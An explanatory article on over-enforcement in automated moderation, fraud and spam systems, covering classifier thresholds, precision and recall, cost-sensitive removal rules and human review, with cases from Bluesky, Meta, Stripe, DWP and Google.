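# Over-enforcement in automated moderation, fraud and spam systems that discount wrong removals

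## What a removal classifier does and how it errs

Automated moderation is the use of software to decide whether a post, account, payment, benefit claim or email breaks a rule, and to act on that decision by deleting, suspending, declining, withholding or hiding the item. Social networks, card companies, mail providers and welfare agencies all use it because they handle far more items than their staff could read. Here, "removal" refers loosely to any of these actions, including declining a payment.

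The systems make two kinds of mistake. A wrong removal, or false positive, is action against something legitimate, such as hiding a holiday photo as pornography or declining an honest customer's card. A miss, or false negative, is a bad item the system leaves alone. Over-enforcement means more wrong removals than people would accept if they counted all the harm each one does.

### From score to action

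Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes its moderation labels as an open stream and released the code of its automatic rules in 2024. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses both to reconstruct the path of a single post through moderation.

When a user uploads a photograph to Bluesky, the platform sends it to Hive, a company that sells image classifiers. Hive's software returns 128 scores between 0 and 1, each for one visual feature, such as sexual activity, visible bleeding or self-harm. Bluesky's rule engine, Automod, compares 16 of those scores with fixed cut-offs. It labels the post "self-harm" if the self-harm score is at least 0.96, and "porn" if the sexual-activity score is at least 0.90. Unless the reader has chosen other settings, the app hides posts labelled "porn", puts a warning in front of those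 labelled "self-harm" and shows those labelled "nudity" without obstruction. The median "porn" label arrived 5.5 seconds after the post. Bluesky may have changed its rules since 2024, but when Singh and colleagues ran 336 automatically labelled images through the public code, it flagged 311.

A removal classifier only produces a confidence score. A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no, and a rule determines what action follows a yes. Meta (2022), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, says that one model predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. A company can therefore make its moderation harsher or milder by changing the threshold or the rule, without changing the classifier.

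A score of 0.96 means a 96% chance that the post is bad only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches real frequencies. With calibrated scores, about 80% of the posts scored 0.8 turn out to be bad. Uncalibrated scores may still rank posts in a sensible order.

Many systems use two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a scheme in which software decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and people decide those in between, which form the review band. Systems vary in how much they leave to people. YouTube reserves automatic decisions for high-confidence cases and says its systems usually only flag a video for a human reviewer. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) describes a system in which software decides essentially every eligible item unless the law requires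 a person, and staff later sample the decisions to estimate their quality.

Card payments are handled in much the same way. Stripe, a company that processes payments for online shops, gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, it blocks payments that score 75 or more by default. Those between 65 and 74 go through, although some shops can queue them for manual review. Visa, the card network, also scores transactions as they happen, and Visa's *Risk Essentials* lets the bank that issued the card set its own rules and risk tolerance.

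The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a classifier on requests for advances of Universal Credit, a benefit that new claimants can ask to draw on before their first regular payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a high score sends the request to an employee, who approves or declines it. The model alone can therefore only delay a payment. The employee does not see the score or know that the model made the referral, and the department mixes in a control group of other requests. The median request was paid after one day if the model flagged it and an employee then approved it, and on the same day if no fraud control had picked it out.

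Email filters use a coarser scale. Microsoft's filter assigns messages a spam confidence level, and the company's *Spam confidence level (SCL) in EOP* lists levels 7 to 9 as high-confidence spam. The default policy delivers these messages to the Junk folder, where recipients can still find them, while stricter policies quarantine them.

### Learned classifiers and fixed rules

Some removals involve no learned score. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020), in *Algorithmic content moderation*, distinguish systems that match from systems that predict. A matching system checks whether a new file is the same as one on a list by reducing each file to a short string of data, called a hash, and comparing the hashes. After a gunman live-streamed the attack on the Al Noor Mosque in Christchurch in March 2019, Facebook added hashes of about 800 versions of the video to a database it shares with other companies,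 to block matching uploads.

An exact hash is easy to evade, since changing the colour of one pixel changes the whole hash. Platforms therefore tend to use perceptual hashes, which tolerate cropping, borders and watermarks but can also match innocent files. Lists of banned words are cruder and also produce false matches, catching harmless words that contain a rude one and harmless uses of the rude word itself.

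Engineers train a predictive system on examples that people have labelled. The system uses patterns in those examples to estimate which category a new item belongs to, without an earlier copy to compare it with. It typically errs on items that resemble a category they don't belong to. Among the Bluesky labels that human annotators rejected, Singh and colleagues found body art that resembled self-harm and film stills flagged as gore. In one cluster of posts labelled "self-harm", users had shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back as political commentary.

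In welfare, the fixed rules are usually data matching, in which software compares what a claimant declared with a record held elsewhere and flags any discrepancy. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, lists data-matching systems among the tools that DWP runs alongside its learned model. A simple matching rule has no score, so nobody can make it more cautious by raising a threshold. Its errors come from bad records or from the assumption that a mismatch means wrongdoing, and they will recur for every claimant in the same position.

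Working systems often combine the two. Bluesky layers hand-written rules on top of learned scores. In the older mail servers that Microsoft's *Spam Confidence Level Threshold* describes, fixed filters ran first, leaving fewer messages for the scoring filter.

### Counting the errors

Take a million posts, of which 10,000 are bad. A system removes 95% of the bad ones and, by mistake, 1% of the rest.

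| | Bad posts | Legitimate posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9,500 | 9,900 (wrong removals) | 19,400 |
| Left alone | 500 (misses) | 980,100 | 980,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four rates describe this table, and each divides by a different total:

- The base rate is the share of all posts that are bad before any filtering: 10,000 of 1,000,000, or 1%.
- Recall is the share of bad posts that the system removed: 9,500 of 10,000, or 95%.
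- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate posts that the system removed: 9,900 of 990,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of removals that were correct: 9,500 of 19,400, or about 49%.

A company running this system could accurately say that it leaves 99% of legitimate posts untouched, and a critic could accurately say that half of its removals are wrong. The 9,900 wrongly removed posts are 1% of all legitimate posts and half of all removals. Legitimate posts outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so 1% of them is about as many as all the bad posts.

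Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is not a useful measure here. The classifier's accuracy is 98.96%, but a system that removed nothing would score 99%. For the same reason, Google's machine-learning course advises against using accuracy when one class is rare.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

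precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *r* stays at 95% and *f* at 1% while one post in ten is bad, precision rises to 91%. It falls sharply when bad posts are rarer. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. At that base rate, the system in the table would have a precision of about 22%, so nearly four removals in five would be wrong even though the software was the same. At the original table's base rate and recall, a precision of 90% would allow only about 1,055 wrong removals, or roughly one legitimate post in 940. The rarer the offence, the lower the false positive rate must be to keep precision high.

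Precision is much easier to estimate than recall. Estimating precision only requires people to check a sample of what the system removed, which is how Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the company's published figure. Estimating recall requires a search through everything the system left alone. Singh and colleagues checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They then checked 1,000 random posts and judged 27 unsafe, of which Bluesky had labelled six, a recall of 22%. That percentage is based on very few posts, and it includes labels that moderators apply by hand as well as automatic ones. Among the ten posts with the sort of harm that the automatic labels cover, Bluesky had caught six. DWP sends a random sample of low-risk requests to its staff so that it can find some of the cases it misses.

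All such figures also depend on someone's judgement of what counts as bad. Singh and colleagues agreed with barely half of the "rude" labels that Bluesky's moderators apply by hand, but they often read replies without the surrounding conversation, so some of those apparent wrong removals may have been correct. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* warns that the people who measure a platform's errors usually share a rulebook and training with the system they are checking, so the error figure can look fine even if the rulebook is wrong.

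### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

With the classifier fixed, the main thing left to adjust is the threshold. Raising it shrinks the set of removals, so wrong removals can only fall or stay level, and misses can only rise or stay level. Suppose the operator of the system in the table raises the threshold until it removes 8,000 of the bad posts and 1,980 of the legitimate ones. Precision goes from 49% to 80%, and misses go from 500 to 2,000. (Precision usually rises with the threshold, but Google notes that it need not do so at every step.)

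Stripe once published figures on its fraud tools for businesses that issue cards, in guidance it has since replaced. When set to favour fraud prevention, the tools caught 25–30% of fraud, and 10–15% of the charges they flagged were fraudulent. When set to favour approvals, they caught 10–15% of fraud, and 25–30% of the charges they flagged were fraudulent. Even at this more lenient setting, at least 70% of flagged charges were legitimate.

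Sometimes no threshold is satisfactory. Tonneau and colleagues tested several hate-speech classifiers on their tweets, and no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model, reached high recall only at very low precision. Much of the difficulty came from tweets that were crude or aggressive but didn't attack a protected group. The scores still ranked the tweets usefully, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2%. Scores too weak to justify automatic removal may therefore still be good enough to choose which tweets a person should read first.

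The trade-off holds for a given classifier, but a better classifier can reduce both errors at once. In the table, a new model that caught 9,700 bad posts and wrongly removed 990 good ones would make fewer errors of both kinds than the old one. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports such an improvement from early tests, in which new AI systems found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and had an error rate over 60% lower. These are the company's own tests in one policy area, but they give reason to doubt that fewer wrong removals always mean more misses.

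Even a better classifier needs a threshold, and its scores alone cannot determine where to set it. Singh and colleagues found 36 harmful images that Bluesky's automatic system had missed. In 22 cases, a relevant score was fairly close to the threshold but below it. In the other 14, the high scores were for features that no rule used. Lower thresholds would have caught some of the 22, but also an unknown number of harmless images. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is relative to a wrong removal, and a simple formula can convert that ratio into a threshold.

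Different people set the threshold in different systems. Bluesky published its cut-offs as fixed numbers in code. An organisation that uses Microsoft's mail service sets its own limit for bulk mail. If the limit is 7, mail scored 6 or less reaches the inbox. Stripe lets shops choose between "Maximize protection", "Balance risk and revenue" and "Maximize revenue", and adjusts its thresholds to match (*Risk setting and risk controls*). Customers whose cards are declined, claimants who are kept waiting and users whose photographs are removed have no such choice, and the people who set the threshold may not count their losses.

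## How error costs set the removal threshold

### Deriving the rule

Take a post that has, according to a calibrated score, a probability *p* of being bad. The operator can remove it or leave it alone. Removal does harm only if the post is legitimate, which has probability 1 − *p*, and leaving it does harm only if it is bad. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong removal and *M* the cost of a miss. On average, removing the post costs (1 − *p*)*W* and leaving it costs *pM*, so removal is cheaper when

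(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*.

Adding *pW* to both sides gives *W* < *p*(*W* + *M*). The operator should therefore remove the post when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a slightly more general form of this threshold, in which correct decisions can also have costs. *W* and *M* then stand for the extra cost of each mistake compared with the correct decision.

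If a miss and a wrong removal are equally costly, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs 9 and a wrong removal costs 1, the threshold is 0.1, and the system removes some posts that are probably legitimate. Ten posts that score exactly 0.1 contain, on average, one bad post and nine good ones. Removing all ten avoids one miss, which would have cost 9, and causes nine wrong removals, which cost 1 each, so the operator breaks even. In Elkan's example, it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate.

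The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so costs of 18 and 2 give the same threshold as costs of 9 and 1. If *R* = *M*/*W*, the threshold is 1/(1 + *R*).

If a miss still costs 9 but the cost of a wrong removal falls to 0.1, the threshold drops to about 0.011. At 0.01, it drops to about 0.0011. At zero, the system removes everything, and a better classifier would make no difference because its scores no longer affect the decision. Elkan shows that labelling every item bad is the best policy when wrongly labelling an item bad costs nothing extra, and calls it a condition of reasonableness that a wrong label should cost more than a right one.

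A very low threshold is sometimes sensible. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, compare missing a bomb on a flight with searching an innocent passenger. If the miss is a million times worse, it makes sense to search anyone with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of carrying a bomb. Airports screen everyone, which is practical because a search takes a few minutes and the passenger still catches the plane.

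### Adding a human reviewer

Besides removing a post or leaving it up, a system can decline to decide, which in moderation usually means passing the post to a person. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) works out the best rule for a system with this third choice. Engineers call it the reject option, where "reject" means declining to decide, not removing the post.

Suppose a miss costs 9, a wrong removal costs 1, and a review costs 0.2 and is always right. If *p* is the probability that a post breaks the rules, leaving it up costs 9*p* on average, which is less than the cost of a review when *p* is below about 0.022. Removing it costs 1 − *p* on average, which is less than the cost of a review when *p* is above 0.8. Posts between these two thresholds go to a reviewer, because review has the lowest average cost there.

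| Score | Cost of leaving | Cost of removing | Cost of review | Best choice | Best choice without reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.20 | Leave | Leave |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Review | Leave |
| 0.30 | 2.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Review | Remove |
| 0.70 | 6.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Review | Remove |
| 0.90 | 8.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Remove | Remove |

Without human reviewers, the threshold for automatic removal drops from 0.8 to 0.1. The operator still weighs wrong removals against missed violations in the same way and uses the same classifier, but the software now deletes posts that have a 70% chance of being legitimate. YouTube faced a similar choice when it lost much of its review staff in 2020.

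In the textbook version of Chow's rule, a wrong removal and a miss each cost 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) shows that the review band is then equivalent to running two cost-sensitive classifiers and sending the items on which they disagree to a person. With a review cost of 0.2, their thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8. The lower cut-off in the table is much lower than 0.2 only because a miss there costs nine times as much.

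Reviewing a post is worthwhile only if the review costs less than the expected cost of letting the software decide. With error costs of 9 and 1, that expected cost peaks at 0.9, for a post at the threshold of 0.1, so the band of posts sent to review disappears once a review costs 0.9. If reviewers make mistakes, the cost of a review should include the expected cost of those mistakes.

The cost of a review also changes from hour to hour. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023, and that a post waiting for review delays the ones behind it. Fixed cut-offs ignore that delay. Their alternative sends a post to a person only if the expected harm of letting the software decide outweighs the delay to other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already in the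 queue. In simulations it did much better than rules that ignore the queue. In the table's example, a long queue might raise the cost of a review from 0.2 to 0.5, which would shrink the review band to scores between about 0.056 and 0.5. The software would then automatically remove a post scored 0.6, which a person would have reviewed at a quieter time.

### Why systems stop short of removing everything

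No large platform deletes all its posts, so even where nobody has written down a cost for wrong removals, something must be acting as one.

The cost of a wrong removal is often lost revenue. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal Meta documents in a story that appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its software put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. That threshold treats one wrong ban as being as bad as 19 missed scammers. This is a rough reading, because the scores may not have been calibrated and Meta could also charge suspected scammers more for their ads instead of banning them. The documents also describe a limit on the team that vetted advertisers, whose actions in the first half of 2025 could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. The limit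 included revenue from scam ads, so even correct removals counted toward it. A manager noted that it also included benign ads blocked by mistake. Meta's spokesman said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the documents gave a selective view.

Fines push in the opposite direction by making misses more expensive for the company. In its documents, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. The European Commission has since said that Meta did too little to limit scam ads. *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook* (Markovic, 2026) puts the possible fine at up to 6% of turnover, which would be more than $10 billion at Meta's 2025 rate of revenue. All these sums are Meta's own gains and losses. The losses of scam victims and wrongly banned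 shops affect the threshold only if they become a cost to Meta.

A shortage of reviewers is another restraint. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta chose which posts to show its reviewers, who handled over 2 million items a day. The system was designed to maximise Integrity Value, which is a post's predicted future views plus a constant, multiplied by the severity of its violation. Meta gave each type of violation a severity score, and legitimate posts scored zero. The only downside of sending a legitimate post to review was therefore the reviewer's time, so with free and unlimited reviewers the system could have sent them everything.

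This system ranked posts for people to check, so a false alarm did not itself remove anything. But Integrity Value was calculated as if reviewers were always right, so a post wrongly judged to be a serious violation would have counted as a success. In a 2021 trial, the new ranking raised Integrity Value by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%), though that figure does not measure wrong removals.

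Staffing can also determine the thresholds directly. *QUEST* (2021) describes a simulator of moderation queues that tests how well different thresholds would use the available reviewers.

Complaints matter to a business when they come from customers who might leave. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), from the moderation company Zefr and two Israeli universities, based the cost of a review on the reviewer's hourly wage and the cost of an error on the business Zefr would lose if customers left over it. They set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an error, and used the same error cost for wrong removals and misses. This method assigns no cost to an error that drives nobody away, so it is a poor fit for a benefits agency, whose claimants cannot switch to another provider.

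Some operators require their systems to be right most of the time. Around 2020, Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's technology chief, told Engadget that the company tried to run its classifiers at a very high threshold, so that "when in doubt, it doesn't take an action" (*Facebook hopes its new AI moderation tools can further counter hate speech*). The threshold varied with the type of content and was quite high for hate speech.

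A minimum precision is a weaker safeguard than a minimum score. If a company requires 80% precision, removals must have an 80% chance of being correct on average, but individual removals can have a much lower chance. A thousand posts scored 0.99 and another thousand scored 0.61 together meet the requirement. With a minimum score of 0.8, the second thousand would have stayed up. As a classifier gets better at the easy cases, a minimum precision allows more doubtful removals.

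### Ratios that nobody states

Spam researchers have sometimes stated their cost ratios explicitly. More often, some other choice sets the ratio, and the people who make that choice may not think of it as a decision about costs.

Engineers can build error costs into training. A standard learning method treats both kinds of mistake equally and produces a classifier that acts at a threshold of 0.5. Engineers can make it act as though the threshold were 0.1 by giving each bad example nine times the weight of a legitimate one in the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Ling and Sheng describe getting the same effect by keeping all the bad examples and only one in nine of the legitimate ones. Elkan proved the general formula behind this method but advised against relying on it, because the common learning methods of the time responded weakly or unpredictably to a change in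 the mix of examples. He recommended training on the data as they come and then applying the costs to the scores, which also keeps the costs visible.

Engineers often discard some of the legitimate training examples so that a classifier can't score well by calling everything legitimate. Going from a 99:1 ratio to an even split also has the same effect as declaring a miss 99 times as costly as a wrong removal. If nobody corrects the scores afterwards, the system starts removing items when the true probability of an offence is only about 0.01. Ling and Sheng mention a convention of setting unknown costs in proportion to rarity, which gives a rare nuisance a higher cost ratio than a common danger.

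Choosing a model on a balanced test set can introduce the same ratio. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful and half benign. The even split exposes a model that flags everything, which would do well on a test of only harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. If a company picked the model with the best overall accuracy on such a test and used it where 1% of posts are harmful, it would be choosing as though a miss were 99 times as bad as a wrong removal.

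Hu compares the models with a formula that includes the base rate of harmful content and the relative cost of misses and wrong removals, and the best model changes with both. OLMo-2-7B does best of the models when 5% or less of the content is harmful and the two errors cost the same. At 5%, if each error costs 1, its errors cost about 0.12 per item, while a system that removed nothing would cost 0.05. Comparisons like this should include the option of removing nothing, which is hard to beat when harmful items are rare and a miss is no worse than a wrong removal.

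A recall target sets the threshold regardless of how many legitimate posts are removed. In the earlier example of a million posts, raising the target from 80% to 95% removes 1,500 more bad posts and 7,920 more legitimate ones, or about 5.3 wrong removals for each extra catch. The higher target makes sense only if a miss is at least 5.3 times as bad as a wrong removal, but a manager can set it without knowing that number. A cap on false positives has the opposite effect because it limits wrong removals, but a manager can set it without deciding how many extra misses that justifies.

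Staff incentives work in much the same way. If managers judge a team only by the bad posts that get through, the team loses nothing by removing posts wrongly, whatever the company's official policy. By contrast, Meta's limit on lost advertising revenue gave its team a reason to limit removals.

### When the scores are wrong

The formula needs reliable probabilities, which many classifiers do not produce. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. Hu corrected them with temperature scaling, which converts each score to log-odds, divides it by a constant and converts it back. The constant, which is larger for more overconfident models, ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between about a sixth and a third of its original size.

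Temperature scaling with a constant of 9 turns a raw score of 0.95 into about 0.58. An operator who set the threshold at 0.95 on Llama's raw scores, intending to treat one wrong removal as equal to 19 misses, would be treating it as equal to about 1.4. Temperature scaling changed none of the decisions in Hu's test, because the models flagged anything above 0.5 and the scaling does not move any score across 0.5. Calibration reduces over-enforcement only if the operator then moves the threshold to match the number of misses they consider equal to one wrong removal.

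A score that is accurate at one base rate of harmful items can be badly wrong at another. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate, assuming that harmful and benign items otherwise look the same as before. Half the items in Hu's test were harmful. If 1% of items are harmful in use, a score that correctly meant a 95% chance of harm in a half-harmful test means about a 16% chance.

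Errors in the scores also misplace the review band. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities are inexact, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, likewise warns against using the rule with scores estimated from data, as nearly all scores are in practice.

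The operator can work around this problem by trying many thresholds on items whose true status is known, adding up the cost of the mistakes at each, and keeping the threshold with the lowest total. Ling and Sheng note that this requires nothing more of the scores than that they rank items sensibly. However, the method needs accurate labels for items of every kind, and Lykouris and Weng stress that a moderation system gets true labels only for posts that people review. If software deletes everything scoring above 0.1 and nobody checks a sample of the deletions, the operator has no evidence for raising the threshold again.

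### When the costs vary or resist measurement

The right threshold for refusing a card payment depends on the size of the purchase, but a single threshold treats all misses as equally costly, and all wrong removals too. In Elkan's illustrative figures, a bank loses $20 by refusing a legitimate purchase, because the refusal annoys the customer, and gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent one. Approving a purchase earns the bank 2% of its value if it is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 purchase when the chance of fraud is above about 40%, a $100 purchase above about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase above about 4%. The figures put the loss from annoying a customer at $20 for every purchase, although having a card declined for $1,000 of plane tickets may be much worse than having it declined for lunch.

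Meta's Integrity Value also varies by item, since it grows with the number of people likely to see a post. A larger audience raises the cost of missing a violating post, but it also raises the cost of removing a legitimate one. If both costs grow in proportion to the audience, their ratio stays the same and so should the threshold. Counting the audience only in the cost of a miss would justify removing popular posts on weaker evidence.

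Elkan warns that people easily make the mistake of measuring costs from different starting points, and the cost formula in Bachar and colleagues seems to contain this mistake. It adds the full cost of every uncaught error and also subtracts the same cost for every error a reviewer catches, so each error counts twice. With calibrated scores and a review cost of 0.64, a consistent formula would send an item to a reviewer when the software's answer had less than a 36% chance of being right. Double counting raises that threshold to 68%. In practice, Bachar and colleagues chose their cut-off by testing values on held-out data, and the best value was usually near 50%.

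A deeper difficulty is that many of these harms have no obvious common unit. Elkan notes that a cost in the formula can be wasted time or the severity of an illness rather than money. Only the ratio of costs matters, so the operator just has to decide how many wrong removals are as bad as one miss. Ling and Sheng say that experts in the field can supply such figures and that researchers usually take them as known, but finding the figure is most of the problem for a moderator weighing a suspended account against a threat of violence.

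Every removal threshold implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a wrong removal, even if nobody states it. If a system acts on cases whose calibrated scores reach *t*, its operator is behaving as though a miss were (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a wrong removal. This is the usual reply to people who refuse to set such a ratio. Some of them hold that no number of deleted holiday photos is as bad as one shared video of a child's abuse, others that savings elsewhere do not make up for an agency wrongly accusing a claimant of fraud. A rule against any automatic removal also involves a tradeoff, since it either takes up reviewers' hours or leaves bad items up.

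The reply's arithmetic is correct, but the ratio implied by a cut-off only describes how a system trades wrong labels against misses in borderline cases. It doesn't show that anyone weighed the harms, let alone weighed them well. If Bluesky's scores were calibrated, its cut-off of 0.96 for "self-harm" would treat one wrong label as being as bad as 24 misses. Its cut-off of 0.90 for "porn" would treat one wrong label as being as bad as only 9, although that label has the harsher default effect. Someone at Bluesky may have had a reason for this, but it is at least as likely that the two scores are on different scales and that someone picked cut-offs that seemed to work.

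A single cost ratio also doesn't reflect who bears the mistakes. A thousand wrong removals count the same in the formula whether they are spread across a platform's users or concentrated in one small community. An operator could assign a higher cost to the concentrated removals, but would have to notice the pattern first. People who object to putting numbers on harms have a point here, though it is an argument for including more in the costs and letting other people dispute them. Leaving the ratio unstated would not protect the small community, because the system would still have a threshold.

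## What counts as over-enforcement

A system over-enforces when it makes more wrong removals than people would accept if they counted all the harm those removals do. Whether it does so depends on what else the operator could have done. In the earlier example of a million posts, raising recall from 80% to 95% added about 5.3 wrong removals for each additional correct one. If a miss does only twice as much harm as a wrong removal, counting the harm to everyone affected, the stricter setting is over-enforcement. If a miss does ten times as much harm, the stricter setting is justified, even though about half of its removals are wrong.

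An error rate alone cannot show over-enforcement, though people often use the word as if it could. In a 2022 review of Meta's moderation in Israel and Palestine, the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) used "over-enforcement" for any mistaken removal or account penalty, and said in a footnote that it had not tried to determine the right rate of enforcement. In that sense nearly every system over-enforces, because nearly all of them make some of these mistakes.

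People can sometimes agree that a system over-enforces even if they disagree about how to weigh wrong removals against missed bad items. If the operator could easily prevent some wrong removals without letting more bad items through, then the current number of wrong removals is too high on any view that gives them some weight.

### Complaints that resemble over-enforcement

Some removals do harm because the rule is too broad, even when the system applies it correctly. In 2021, Meta's policy on dangerous organisations banned praise of groups it had designated, including praise for what they did as a government. Hamas governed Gaza, so, as BSR noted, the policy kept Palestinians from sharing kinds of political content that Israelis could share. Deleting these posts was correct under the rule, so a more accurate classifier would delete more of them. Raising the threshold would save a few by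 accident, but protecting the rest would require changing the rule.

A mistake about context does produce a wrong removal. The system correctly detects nudity, a slur or a wound, but lacks the context that makes the item legitimate. A few such mistakes don't show that the system makes too many wrong removals, and raising the threshold may not prevent them. The 1863 photograph that Bluesky labelled "self-harm" shows a badly scarred back, so even a very good detector of scars could give it a high score.

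Large platforms also make many wrong removals even when nearly all their removals are correct. *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a study of deleted comments by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, reports that Google removed 853 million YouTube comments in the first quarter of 2023. If 99% of those removals were correct, about 8.5 million were wrong. That is a good reason to offer appeals, but it doesn't show that YouTube should remove less, since a threshold high enough to keep those comments might also let through many times as many bad ones.

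Finally, an operator may accept extra wrong removals after weighing all the harm they cause. During the fighting of May 2021, Meta reduced the visibility of every repeatedly reshared post in Israel and Palestine to lower the risk that online content would contribute to violence offline. The measure was bound to affect harmless posts, but it may still have been justified. A deliberate choice can also be over-enforcement if the people making it overlook some of the harm. That may have happened in 2023, when Meta's software, operating under lowered thresholds, removed a video from Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza.

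### How far a system ignores wrong removals

Critics often say that a system ignores its wrong removals. This can mean that its operator gives them no weight, gives them too little, or gives them weight in principle but never counts how many there are.

Few documented systems give wrong removals no weight, since a system that did would remove everything. A zero weight is easier to find in one part of a larger system, such as a team judged only on what it misses, or a law that fines platforms only for what they leave up. Other pressures, such as lost revenue, may still limit removals.

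Most systems are more likely to give wrong removals too little weight than none at all, but too little is harder to prove. A company that counts the customers it loses, but not the harm to customers who have nowhere else to go, gives wrong removals some weight, but not enough. To show this, a critic has to put a figure on the full harm and persuade other people to accept it.

An operator may also care about wrong removals but not know how many it makes. *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022) describes Google's goal as preventing abuse "while minimizing the risk of an incorrect suspension". That goal can guide the choice of a threshold only if someone estimates how often suspensions are incorrect. In May 2021, Meta gave wrong removals some weight, since it reversed mistakes when users appealed, but BSR still recommended that it set up a team or procedure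 to gauge both kinds of error systematically during a crisis. An operator that relies on appeals misses the wrong removals that users don't appeal. At Meta, those users also kept the strikes from the removals, and the strikes made their later posts harder to find.

An operator that gives wrong removals too little weight needs to weigh them more heavily against missed abuse, while one that never counts them could start by having people check a random sample of removals.

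### Photographs that matched the category

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed swelling in his toddler's genitals to track it for a doctor. His phone backed up the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them as child sexual abuse material. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) reported his case and a similar one in Houston. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, medical professionals had asked both fathers for the pictures, and Google's employees made the same mistake as its software. Google reported the fathers to the authorities without telling the men, and local police investigated. Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents’ Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse* notes that the police found no crime in either case, but Google kept both accounts permanently closed.

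The detector worked in a narrow sense, since it was designed to find sexual images of children, and a close photograph of a child's genitals is about as near to that category as an innocent picture can be. The photographs were legitimate because the doctor had requested them, but the images alone could not show that. Without that context, the system removed them wrongly, and the human check failed to catch the error.

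Whether it was also over-enforcement depends on which of Google's actions you look at. Missing a real case could leave a child with an abuser, so even someone who fully counted the harm to innocent parents might want software to flag such pictures for human review at a fairly low score. Closing an account harms an innocent person much more than a private check does, so it needs stronger evidence. Mark, for example, had relied on Gmail since the mid-2000s and also had his phone plan with Google.

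Keeping the accounts closed after the police had cleared the fathers is the hardest action to defend. The police already knew about the photographs, so reopening the accounts would probably have allowed little extra harm. Google could reply that a closed investigation doesn't prove innocence, and that a chance of guilt above 0.1% is enough when a miss is a thousand times as bad as a wrong removal. But that ratio should count only the extra harm that reopening the account would allow, not the whole harm of child abuse.

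Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022) reports that Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts in 2021 over child abuse material. If 99.9% of those closures were correct, Google would have wrongly closed about 270 accounts. The true number could be far lower or far higher, and nobody outside Google can tell which.

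The context was easier to see in another case, from October 2020, when a user in Brazil posted a pink image on Instagram to raise awareness of the signs of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of breasts with descriptions of symptoms, and five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. Facebook's software removed the post as nudity, although the company's rules allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness. The company restored it after the Oversight Board, a body it had created to review its moderation decisions, took up the case. The Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA*, from January 2021, formally overturned the removal.

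Here too, the software had correctly detected nipples. But the image also contained the title and descriptions that made it permissible, so a better classifier could have used them. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* records that the Board asked the company to improve its detection of images with overlaid text. That change could keep legitimate posts up without letting through more pornography.

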